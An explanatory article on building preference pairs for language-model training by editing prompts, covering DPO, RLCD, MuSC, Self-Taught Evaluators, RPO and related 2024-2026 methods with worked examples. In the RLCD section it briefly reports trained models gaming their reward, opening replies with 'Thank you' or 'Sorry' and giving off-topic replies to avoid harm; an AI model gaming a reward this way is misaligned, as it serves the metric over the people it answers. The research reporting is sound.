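# Building preference pairs by editing instructions

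## Preference pairs and why flawless chosen responses are scarce

Developers turn a large language model into a usable assistant through several stages of training. In one of the later stages, preference training, the model learns from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or a program has marked as better. The better one is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. Training makes the model more likely to write something like the chosen response and less likely to write something like the rejected one. The prompt, or instruction, is all the text the model has to respond to, including any system message, which is the standing text that a company puts ahead of whatever its users type.

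Many prompts consist largely of separate requirements. A system message for a shop assistant might ask for fewer than 200 words, a closing question and a professional tone. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction $x$ as carrying constraints $c_1, \ldots, c_m$ and defines a checking function that equals 1 when a response satisfies a constraint and 0 when it does not. A response is perfect if it satisfies every constraint in the prompt. A short program called a verifier can check a word limit, but developers usually ask another language model, known as a judge, to check for a professional tone.

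Developers commonly build preference pairs by running a model several times on the same prompt, having a judge grade the responses, and pairing a high grade with a low one. In the method described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge scored most responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest. According to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), the developers also required the chosen response to score at least 8 and beat the rejected one by at least 2 points, and they ended up with 98,273 pairs. Some teams still make part of the data by hand. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), people constructed and annotated the pairs that taught instruction constraints, which were part of a set of more than 100,000 that also covered writing and safety.

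Another way to build a preference pair is to edit the prompt until one response fits it and the other does not. The appeal of this method depends on how preference training uses a pair and how rarely a model satisfies every constraint at once.

### From a comparison to a training signal

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for the outcomes of pairwise contests. In its original form, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, restate, each competitor $i$ has a positive score $p_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A competitor with a score of 3 beats one with a score of 1 three times in four. For language models the competitors are responses, and the score is the exponential of a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected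 one (winner and loser), the formula becomes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has a chance of about 88%.

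Earlier systems fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trained the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave the separate model out. They started from the same goal as the older systems: earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the language model as it stood before preference training. The model that best meets this goal has a known mathematical form, and solving that form for the reward gives

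$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the reference counts. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too expensive to work out. But it depends on the prompt alone. When both responses stand beside the same prompt, $Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. It is easiest to read with a shorthand for the log ratio of the two models' probabilities:

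$$s_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the numerical weights that training adjusts, while the reference model stays fixed. The log ratio is positive when training has made a response more probable and negative when training has made it less probable. For $N$ preference pairs, numbered by $i$, the loss is the average

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]\Big).$$

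At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are usually the same, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then multiplies the probability of the chosen response by $e^2$ (about 7) and divides that of the rejected response by $e^3$ (about 20). With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to about 0.47. Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the step is larger for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

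The label marks an entire response as chosen or rejected, and the loss has no term for individual constraints. If the chosen response met four of six constraints, a training step raises the probability of the whole text, including the parts that fail the other two.

In the standard recipe, the prompt $x$ in the loss is the one that produced both responses, but the formula can be computed for any prompt and any two texts. A developer can therefore choose the training prompt, meaning the prompt paired with the responses during training, after seeing the responses.

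### Why counting satisfied constraints misleads

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses an instruction with six constraints, A to F, to illustrate the problem. One response satisfies A, B, C and D, and the other satisfies D, E and F. A developer who counts satisfied constraints marks the first response as chosen, with a narrow win of 4 to 3.

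The responses actually agree only on D, which both satisfy, so their gap, the number of constraints on which they differ, is 5. The chosen response is better on A, B and C but worse on E and F. If E asks for a closing question and F asks for an emoji, the training prompt asks for both, but the chosen response has neither and the rejected response has both. A DPO step on this pair then makes the closing question and the emoji less likely under a prompt that asks for them. The pair therefore teaches the model to follow A, B and C but ignore E and F.

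A little algebra shows how much of this a total can hide. Let $a$ be the number of constraints that only the chosen response satisfies, and $b$ the number that only the rejected response satisfies. The gap is $a+b$ and the difference in totals is $a-b$, so

$$b = \frac{\text{gap} - \text{difference in totals}}{2}.$$

In the example, $b = (5-1)/2 = 2$, so the chosen response does worse on two constraints, and training on the pair teaches those two backwards. The difference in totals equals the gap only when $b$ is zero. The chosen response then dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Requiring a minimum lead in total score does not guarantee dominance. A response that wins on five constraints and loses on three leads by 2, but training on the pair still teaches three constraints backwards.

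Selecting pairs by total constraints satisfied can also discard useful ones. Suppose one response satisfies A, B and C and the other satisfies D, E and F. A developer would discard this pair because the score is tied at 3 to 3, even though the responses differ on all six constraints and so provide as much information about them as any pair could.

The backward lessons probably do less harm than the example alone suggests. Over a large dataset, responses with higher totals will satisfy any particular constraint more often than responses with lower totals, so the lessons about E should be correct on average. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO raised the average score of all four of their models on the main test. Still, the backward lessons are label noise, meaning that the chosen response in these pairs is not better in the way that training assumes. This noise wastes part of the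 data and weakens the signal, especially for constraints that models seldom satisfy, because those have few correct lessons to offset the wrong ones.

Judges also add noise. Two samples from one prompt are often similar, so a judge has little basis for choosing between them. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) describes a case in which both responses helped a user who wanted to damage someone's reputation. The judge, a small model by present standards, gave one a 58% probability of being better, and its preference was even weaker for more than half of the pairs in that dataset. Stronger judges make fewer such mistakes, but they don't help with the E and F problem, which arises even if every check is correct.

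### The price of a perfect response

One remedy is to require a perfect chosen response. A perfect response satisfies everything, so $b$ is zero whatever the other response is, and any imperfect response can serve as the rejected one. Developers can look for perfect responses by rejection sampling, drawing many responses to a prompt and keeping those that pass a check.

The difficulty is that success has to happen on all constraints together. If a model satisfies each of $k$ constraints with probability $q$, and the outcomes are independent, a response is perfect with probability $q^k$. Among $n$ independent samples, the probability that at least one is perfect is

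$$1 - (1 - q^k)^n.$$

A realistic value for $q$ is 72%. Huang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, satisfied 71.89% of the constraints in SysBench, a test of how well models follow system messages over several turns of conversation. With eight constraints, $0.72^8$ is about 0.07, so about 7% of responses are perfect. If a developer generates five responses and checks all forty constraints, the chance of finding a perfect response is about 31%. Finding one takes about 14 samples on average, and 40 samples give a 95% chance of finding one.

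Perfect responses quickly become scarcer as instructions get longer. Five samples contain a perfect response 79% of the time when the instruction has four constraints, but only 9% of the time when it has twelve. This affects the makeup of the data as well as its cost. A developer who keeps only the prompts for which sampling succeeded will be left mostly with short, easy instructions and will lose most of the long ones, from which the model has the most to learn.

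Independence is a simplification. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with up to twelve program-checkable constraints. Within a response, failures on different constraints were close to independent, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.067. Highly correlated constraints usually depended on the same feature of the text, so a wrong number of sentences broke several at once. At eight constraints, the models satisfied each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Independence would predict $0.41^8$, or less than 0.1%, for all eight. The actual rate was presumably higher because a few strong models supplied most of the perfect responses. The formula should therefore be applied to the rate for one model on one kind of prompt, because an average over many models will give misleading results.

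The independence assumption is much less accurate across repeated samples. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, the success rate rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected from independent attempts. The models tended to repeat the same failure. If the gain shrank by a similar proportion in the example above, five samples would contain a perfect response for roughly 17% of prompts instead of 31%.

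Some constraints also interfere with each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested constraints in pairs and set aside the pairs that no text could satisfy. Of the remaining pairs, about 12% failed together significantly more often than their separate rates predicted. No response in the test satisfied both a request for exactly five bullet points and a request for a section headed "Assumptions", although the two are compatible.

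The 7% and 31% figures are therefore rough, and the 31% is more likely too high than too low. They are still of the right order, since Huang and colleagues found a perfect response among five samples 23% of the time for instructions with five or more constraints. The figures are higher for better models. If a model satisfied each constraint 90% of the time, five samples would include a perfect response to an eight-constraint prompt 94% of the time. But developers also give better models longer instructions, and even GPT-5.5, the strongest model in Vasileva's test, satisfied every constraint less than half the time once prompts had seven.

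### Changing the prompt instead

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways around the shortage of good pairs: sampling and filtering responses, having a model correct the faulty parts of a response, and altering the instruction. The first two keep the prompt fixed and use computation to get a better response. The third works because a response is perfect or flawed only relative to a particular prompt. For example, a 260-word reply breaks a 200-word limit but satisfies a 200-word minimum. Rewriting one line of the prompt takes far less computation than generating a dozen more samples, and it works even when the model almost never produces a perfect response to the original prompt.

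However, an edited prompt may contain a request that no user would make, or instructions that contradict each other. A faulty edit mislabels the pair, just as a faulty judge would.

Developers can edit instructions to build pairs in three ways. They can write two opposed versions of a prompt before generating anything, sample a response first and then reverse the constraints it broke, or take two related instructions and use each one's response as the wrong answer to the other. The table shows where the two responses come from in each case and which prompt accompanies them in training.

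| Route | Prompt that produced the chosen response | Prompt that produced the rejected response | Training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts (Yang and colleagues) | Starting prompt plus words that encourage the desired quality | Starting prompt plus words that encourage the opposite | Starting prompt without the added words |
| Reversal after sampling (Huang and colleagues) | Original prompt | Original prompt | Original prompt with the constraints that the chosen response broke turned into their opposites |
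| Two crossed instructions (Zhang and colleagues) | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 1 (under instruction 2, the two responses trade places) |

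## Generating the two responses from contrasting prompts

A developer makes two copies of a prompt, then adds words that encourage a quality, such as harmlessness, to one and words that discourage it to the other. The model answers each copy once. The developer labels the response to the first copy as preferred and the response to the second as rejected, so nobody has to compare them. Training uses the original prompt, without the added words.

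The half of this method that uses an encouraging prompt is older and is called context distillation. A developer adds helpful text to a prompt, collects the model's response, and fine-tunes the model to give that response without the added text, so that it learns to behave as if the text were always there. The same model often generates the responses and trains on them, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model to supply them. But each prompt yields only one response, which the model learns to imitate, including its flaws. Flaws matter less in a preference pair, because the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one.

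### How RLCD makes and uses a pair

Yang and colleagues added the discouraging prompt in RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation). They started with a language model not yet trained as an assistant and a set of conversations that each stop where the assistant should reply. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a positive and a negative prompt. Both copy the conversation and add a short description in parentheses just before the reply, for example "harmless response" in one and "harmful response" in the other.
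2. Run the model once on each prompt.
3. Label the response to the positive prompt as chosen and the other as rejected.
4. Train a preference model on the pairs. It starts as a copy of the same untrained model, gives each response a score of its own, and learns to score the chosen response higher.
5. Use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The language model answers prompts similar to those in the data, the preference model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual penalty on drift from the starting model applies.

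DPO could replace the last two steps, though Yang and colleagues did not try it.

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. Similar wording matters because the label does not separate the intended difference from accidental ones. If the positive prompt also produces longer or more formal replies, the preference model will learn to reward length or formality. They found that small hints in the prompt were enough to create a contrast, and they advise developers to give similar wording priority over pushing strongly for the desired quality.

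When their descriptions mentioned politeness, the trained model soon learned to raise its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions. In another experiment, the descriptions covered only harmlessness, not helpfulness. The trained model then often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything harmful.

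For example, an instruction might be to reply to a customer whose parcel is late, in fewer than 200 words, with a professional tone and a closing question. The developer might add "professional reply" to one copy of the instruction and "unprofessional reply" to the other. If the model writes a courteous apology for the first and a sarcastic one for the second, and both stay within the word limit and end with a question, training on the pair teaches only tone.

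The word limit and the closing question appear in both prompts, so ideally both responses satisfy them equally often, and training on many pairs has no net effect on how well the model follows them. But a model prompted to sound unprofessional may also ramble or forget the question, and training on those pairs would reinforce these constraints too. If the professional replies exceeded the word limit more often, training could instead make the model worse at following it.

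### What RLCD improved

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, in all their experiments. They generated the pairs with either that model or the 30-billion-parameter version. The three tasks were staying harmless in conversations that often contained offensive text, giving helpful answers to people who wanted information or advice, and turning a story premise into an outline. Each task had about 40,000 starting prompts. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and picked one pair at random for each conversation. They used one pair for helpfulness and three for outlines.

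The main baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge labels two responses to the same prompt. Here the model that generated the responses also judged them. For each comparison, human raters scored 200 pairs of final outputs on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 picked the better output in 1,000 pairs. The two human scores in the table add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

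| Task and measure | 7B generator: human scores, RLCD to RLAIF | 7B generator: GPT-4 preferred RLCD | 30B generator: human scores, RLCD to RLAIF | 30B generator: GPT-4 preferred RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness task, harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 84.8% | 4.71 to 4.29 | 60.3% |
| Harmlessness task, helpfulness | 4.64 to 4.36 | 71.0% | 4.50 to 4.50 | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness task | 5.88 to 3.12 | 85.4% | 4.51 to 4.49 | 47.8% |
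| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 78.5% | 4.76 to 4.24 | 35.9% |

With the 7B generator, RLCD won every comparison, usually by a wide margin. With the 30B generator, most of that lead disappeared, and GPT-4 preferred RLAIF on helpfulness and outlines. Chance could not explain the outline result, but it could explain the helpfulness result, since a method's share of wins in 1,000 evenly matched comparisons would often differ from 50% by 2 points. Yang and colleagues point out that the human raters never preferred RLAIF, and they suggest that GPT-4 may disagree with people more often when outputs are this good.

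RLCD's lead over RLAIF probably shrank because the larger model was a better judge. RLAIF did badly at 7B because its labels were poor, and a stronger labeller fixes that. Current judges are much stronger than either model, so the 7B results are weak evidence that contrasting prompts would beat a good judge today. RLCD's labels were also far from perfect. They matched those of a reward model trained on human preferences 54% to 74% of the time, depending on the task and the generator. RLCD's helpfulness win at 7B may also be partly due to length, since its answers there were more than three times as long as RLAIF's.

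RLCD's advantage over context distillation was more consistent. For this baseline, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the responses to the positive prompts alone. GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 62% to 90% of comparisons across all tasks and both generators. Human raters mostly agreed, although they saw no real difference in harmlessness at 7B (4.51 versus 4.49). The rejected responses therefore seem to have added something that the good examples lacked, though RLCD also used reinforcement learning and the baseline did not.

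To test whether the encouraging words alone could explain the result, Yang and colleagues also gave RLAIF the positive prompt for both responses. At 7B, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 71% to 90% of comparisons, about as often as before. The better wording improved both responses in RLAIF's pairs but did not widen the difference between them. When the researchers instead mixed 20% human-labelled pairs into both methods' data, RLCD's share fell to between 56% and 69%, so RLCD helps a developer less if they already have some reliable labels.

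### Dropping constraints from an instruction

A broad description such as "professional reply" suits a single quality. An instruction with many constraints needs a contrast for each one, and writing these by hand would be slow. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model make the contrasts itself. The model first breaks an instruction into its separate constraints. The procedure then drops about 30% of them at random but always keeps the first, which usually states the basic task. The model writes one instruction from the full list and another from the shortened list, then answers both. The answer to the full instruction becomes the chosen response, and the other answer becomes the rejected response.

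The parcel instruction has four constraints if the task itself counts as one: reply to the customer, stay under 200 words, close with a question and keep a professional tone. If the procedure drops the closing question, what remains is an instruction to write a professional reply about the late parcel in under 200 words. A typical answer to it might end with "Kind regards", while the answer to the full instruction ends by offering a refund or a replacement and asking which the customer would like. Only the second ending satisfies the full instruction. Because both answers are competent replies on the same subject, the missing question is easier to notice than it would be if one reply were deliberately bad.

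The rejected answer can still turn out to have a closing question, because models often add one unprompted. The chosen answer can also lack one, since MuSC does not check it. Let $q$ be the rate at which the model satisfies a constraint that is in the instruction, and $u$ the rate at which it satisfies the same constraint when the instruction omits it. If the two responses are independent, then for a dropped constraint

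$$P(\text{correct lesson}) = q(1-u), \qquad P(\text{backward lesson}) = (1-q)\,u,$$

and the difference between them is $q-u$. Take the 72% from the earlier Llama example for $q$ and, for illustration, 30% for $u$. About 50% of pairs then teach the closing question correctly, 8% teach it backwards, and in the other 41% or so the two responses do not differ on it. For a constraint that stays in both instructions, both rates are $q$. About 20% of pairs teach it correctly and another 20% teach it backwards, so the lessons cancel on average but still add noise.

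Dropping a constraint from the prompt is most useful for training when the model rarely satisfies that constraint by chance. It does not reduce the shortage of perfect responses, because the chosen response is an ordinary sample that may break any of the constraints.

Huang and colleagues reduce the effect of this noise by weighting each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at one step. They measure how uncertain the model is about the next token, once with the full instruction and once with the shortened one. In the chosen response, a token's weight is the first uncertainty divided by the second, and in the rejected response it is the reverse, with a ceiling of 2. The weight is 1 where dropping the constraint doesn't change the model's uncertainty. They then use the weights in a version of the DPO loss that adds up the log ratios token by token.

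The main experiment used 2,000 existing instructions and two open models that had already been through preference training. On CFBench, which tests instructions with many constraints, the share of constraints that Llama-3 8B Instruct satisfied rose from 64% to 69%, and the share of instructions where it satisfied every constraint rose from 24% to 30%. Qwen2 7B Instruct rose from 74% to 79% and from 36% to 44% on the same two measures. A rival method, in which the model graded its own samples, raised these four scores by at most 3 points. The gains were larger for two Llama models that had only been fine-tuned, with one rising from 54% of constraints to 66% and the other from 56% to 70%.

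The paper reports 69% of constraints and 30% of instructions for Llama in its main results, but 71% and 34% elsewhere for what looks like the same run, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little. The figures are also uncertain because GPT-4o did all the grading, without human raters.

The token weights also account for part of the gain. Huang and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with two other preference losses, with and without the weights. With dropped constraints alone, the model met between 67% and 70% of constraints, and using the weights raised this by up to 3 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, some runs without weights scored below the original model. Huang and colleagues also found that dropping a constraint worked better than writing its opposite or replacing it with an unrelated one.

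### Answering a similar but different question

A rejected response can also be a good answer to a different instruction. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov et al., 2024) uses this idea to train judges. A model first answers an instruction normally, which gives the chosen response. It then writes a new instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. For the parcel instruction, the model might write a polite, well-organized reply to a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. A judge that scored only fluency and tone would not mark this reply down.

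Wang and colleagues built such pairs from 20,582 reasoning questions that people had put to chatbots. The judge being trained gave 15 verdicts on each pair, each with written reasoning. For each pair, they kept one verdict that agreed with the label and discarded the pair if no verdict agreed. They fine-tuned Llama-3 70B Instruct on these examples, then used the improved judge to produce verdicts for the next round. The filter probably removes some pairs with faulty labels, such as those where the new instruction means the same as the old one. It also removes correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for the current judge.

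The judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds, and to 88.7% with a majority vote over 32 verdicts. Training the same model on human-labelled comparisons gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% at best, so the automatic pairs did at least as well as human labels here. Most of the improvement was in safety and in chat questions with deceptively good wrong answers. Accuracy on reasoning, the subject of the training questions, rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%.

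Other tests showed smaller gains. Agreement with human raters rose from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, and from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2, a human-labelled set. RewardBench may therefore overstate the method's benefit, perhaps because its harder chat section tests the skill that the pairs train, noticing when a fluent answer misses the question.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling a model to write a bad answer to the original instruction. A judge trained for one round on those pairs scored 80.7%, against 83.8% with the similar-question pairs. Answers that are bad on purpose probably have obvious faults that a judge can learn to spot without reading the instruction closely.

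### Asking for a stated score

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, used numerical scores to control how much the two responses differed. Before the prompt, they put a request for a response worth 10 out of 10 to get the chosen response, and a request for one worth 3 to get the rejected response. They then removed both requests and trained on the original prompt with a relative of DPO. They chose this method because small models are weak judges. When they had Mistral-7B grade its own responses out of 5, about 80% received a 4, which left few usable pairs.

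Their theory treats a requested score as evidence about the response. Let $f(x,y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ the requested score. If a score is most probable when it matches the true quality, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\pi(y \mid x, r) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\; e^{-\gamma\,(f(x,y)-r)^2}.$$

The model is still more likely to produce responses that it would have written anyway, but the probability shifts towards those whose quality is close to $r$. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of this shift. If $\gamma$ is small, requests for a 3 and a 10 produce similar responses, and many pairs will have the wrong label. The most doubtful assumption in the formula is that the responses the model produces for a 3 or a 10 match those scores in real quality. Xu and colleagues checked this by scoring responses with a separate reward model, and the average reward rose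 with the requested score.

Xu and colleagues trained in three rounds and made the pairs harder each time by raising the score requested for the rejected response from 3 to 5 and then to 7 (a passage describing the method gives 9 instead of 7 for the last round). The starting model had already been through preference training and won 21.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length. The three rounds raised this to 23.4%, 24.2% and 25.9%. When they kept the rejected score at 3 throughout, the win rate stayed near 23% in the later rounds. A version of Mistral-7B that already followed instructions improved from 30.4% to 34.5%. Scores on MT-Bench changed little for either model.

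Adding a request for a perfect score to each test prompt also raised the starting model's win rate slightly, to 22.5%, without any training. But its MT-Bench score fell from 6.0 to 5.5 because the model introduced its answers with remarks about how many points they deserved. Xu and colleagues had to filter such remarks out of their training data. This problem is common when the prompts that produce the responses differ from the training prompt, because the responses may refer to words missing from it.

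### Rubrics and hints in 2026

More recent work uses contrasting prompts inside larger training systems. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to answer questions and to write rubrics, lists of criteria for grading the answers to a particular question. A small, fixed judge applies the rubric, and its grades serve as rewards for the answers. The model uses preference pairs to learn to write good rubrics, earning a higher reward when its rubric leads the judge to grade the chosen response well above the rejected one.

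Two of EvoLM's three kinds of pair come from edited prompts. For an inferred-question pair, the model guesses which question a response answers, then answers the guessed question to produce the rejected response. This resembles the method of Wang and colleagues, except that the change in the question comes from an imperfect guess. If the guess is exactly right, both responses answer the same question and the label is close to random. For a rubric-conditioned pair, the model writes the chosen response with a rubric in the prompt and the rejected one without it. The third kind keeps the original prompt and pairs a current response with one from earlier in training.

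Pairs from edited prompts were enough to train a model to write better rubrics. Using rubrics that Qwen3-8B, the model in the main experiment, wrote before training, the judge chose the right response in 26.2% of cases on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Training on inferred questions alone raised this to 47.2%, and training on rubric-conditioned pairs alone raised it to 46.0%.

The effect on the answers was much smaller. The model averaged 67.5% over twelve benchmarks when its rewards came from untrained rubrics. When Li and colleagues alternated between training rubrics and training answers, it averaged 68.6% with either kind of edited-prompt pair and 69.3% with pairs of current and earlier responses. A mixture of all three gave 67.8%, although the paper describes that mixture as the default. The best result therefore used no edited prompts, but the differences are small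 enough that another run might rank the methods differently.

*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applied the contrast to single tokens, using mathematics and logic puzzles where a program can check the final answer. Reinforcement learning on such problems usually gives every token in a response the same credit or blame. One way to assign credit more precisely is to show the model a correct solution as a hint and measure how much the hint changes the probability of each token the model wrote without it. Tokens that become more probable presumably belong to good reasoning.

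Pan and colleagues found that the hint mostly affected style. A model that has seen the solution writes more briefly and confidently, so the log probabilities of words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" changed about three times as much as those of numbers and mathematical symbols (0.263 against 0.083 on average). Training on this signal shortened responses and was sometimes unstable.

Their remedy was to subtract the effect of a wrong hint. For token $y_t$ in a response to problem $x$, with $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, the basic signal is

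$$e_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, \text{correct hint}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, \text{wrong hint}, y_{<t}).$$

Both hints use the same template, which presents even the wrong solution as correct. Any change in style that comes from seeing a solution should then appear in both terms and largely cancel. This is a stricter form of RLCD's rule about similar wording. Here, though, the two prompts re-score an existing response instead of generating a pair.

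A single wrong hint was unreliable because wrong solutions contain different kinds of errors, and a hint with one kind gives little information about a response with another. Pan and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities under four wrong solutions from the model's own failed attempts. They never used a response as its own hint, because the model becomes extremely confident about text it has just seen. Whether training reinforces or discourages a token still depends on whether the program accepted the final answer, and the signal only adjusts how strongly.

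On Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning without hints averaged 77.0% on three mathematics tests and 63.1% on logic puzzles. A method that used only the correct hint did worse, at 74.8% and 61.5%, but adding wrong hints raised its scores to 78.4% and 68.2%. Pan and colleagues also added wrong hints to two earlier methods, where the average gains were smaller, between 0.1 and 1.4 points.

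## Reversing the constraints that a sampled response broke

Reverse preference optimization (RPO) edits the prompt after the model has answered it. The developer finds out which constraints a response broke and turns each of them into its opposite, which gives a prompt that the response follows completely. Huang and colleagues introduced RPO in the paper that contains the six-constraint example above. (MuSC, which drops constraints, comes from a different team.)

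A contrasting prompt encourages a difference between two responses, but the difference may not appear. RPO avoids this risk because the developer edits the prompt to match differences that a judge has already found.

### The procedure

RPO starts from an instruction and a list of its constraints.

1. Run the model five times on the instruction.
2. Ask a judge whether each response satisfies each constraint.
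3. Pick one response as the chosen response. Keep the constraints it satisfies, and have a language model rewrite each constraint it breaks as the opposite.
4. Pick as the rejected response another sample that differs from the chosen one on at least one constraint.
5. Exchange the roles. Go back to the original instruction and reverse the constraints that the other response broke.

Each pair goes into training with its own edited prompt. If the chosen response already meets every constraint, there is nothing to reverse, and the result is an ordinary preference pair.

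In symbols, let $V(y, c_i)$ be the checking function introduced earlier (1 for satisfied, 0 for broken), and let $\neg c_i$ be the opposite of $c_i$. The edited prompt $\tilde{x}$ contains the constraints

$$\tilde{c}_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } V(y_w, c_i) = 1, \\ \neg c_i & \text{if } V(y_w, c_i) = 0. \end{cases}$$

If each reversed constraint is the exact opposite of the original, a response satisfies $\tilde{c}_i$ exactly when it got the same verdict on $c_i$ as the chosen response. The chosen response therefore satisfies all $m$ constraints, and a rejected response that differs from it on $g$ of them satisfies $m - g$, so every difference between the two now favours the chosen response.

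In the six-constraint example, one response satisfied A to D and the other D to F. Reversing E and F changes the scores from 4 and 3 to 6 and 1, and the preferred response no longer fails any constraint that the rejected one satisfies. Huang and colleagues describe this as a larger gap between the responses. Here, the gap means the number of constraints on which the responses differ, and it stays at 5. The difference in total scores grows from 1 to 5.

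Usable pairs are much easier to find than perfect responses. A model that satisfies each of eight constraints 72% of the time, as in the earlier example, breaks about two per response on average. Two independent responses would differ on about three constraints and match on all eight less than 2% of the time. Repeated samples tend to share the same failures, so real responses match more often than that, but five samples will usually include two that differ on at least one constraint.

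### A worked example

Suppose the shop's instruction asks for a reply to a customer about a late parcel. The reply should have fewer than 200 words, end with a question, contain a metaphor and contain no emoji. The judge gives these verdicts on two of the five responses:

| Constraint | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 words | Satisfies | Breaks |
| Ends with a question | Satisfies | Satisfies |
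| Contains a metaphor | Breaks | Satisfies |
| Contains no emoji | Breaks | Breaks |

A developer who counts satisfied constraints would discard this pair as a tie, 2 to 2. RPO makes two training pairs from it. With response 1 as the chosen response, the edited prompt reverses the metaphor and emoji constraints:

> Reply to the customer about the late parcel. Use fewer than 200 words. End with a question. Do not use a metaphor. Include at least one emoji.

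Response 1 satisfies all four constraints, and response 2 satisfies only the two about the question and the emoji. With response 2 as the chosen response, the edited prompt reverses the length and emoji constraints:

> Reply to the customer about the late parcel. Use 200 words or more. End with a question. Include a metaphor. Include at least one emoji.

Now response 2 satisfies all four constraints and response 1 satisfies two. The gap is 2 in both pairs because the responses differ only on length and metaphor. A model therefore can't learn about the question or emoji constraints from either pair, although both edited prompts request the emoji that the shop wanted to avoid.

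Exchanging the roles doubles the data and also trains the model to use the constraints. Response 1 is preferred when the prompt asks for a short reply without a metaphor, and response 2 is preferred when it asks for a long reply with one. If the model ignored the constraints and made response 1 more likely under both prompts, its loss would fall on one pair and rise on the other, so it can lower both losses only by taking the constraints into account. The exchange also cancels accidental differences between the responses. If response 1 happens to be friendlier, the friendlier response is preferred in one pair and rejected in the other, whereas with a single pair the model could learn to be friendly instead of brief.

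### The loss and its margin

RPO uses the DPO loss with the edited prompt in place of the original and one extra term. For a single pair with gap $g$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(\tilde{x}, y_w) - s_\theta(\tilde{x}, y_l)\big] - \gamma g\Big).$$

Both log ratios $s_\theta$ use the same edited prompt, so $Z(\tilde{x})$ still cancels. The extra term $\gamma g$ is a margin that requires a bigger lead for the chosen response when the two responses differ on more constraints. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.05.

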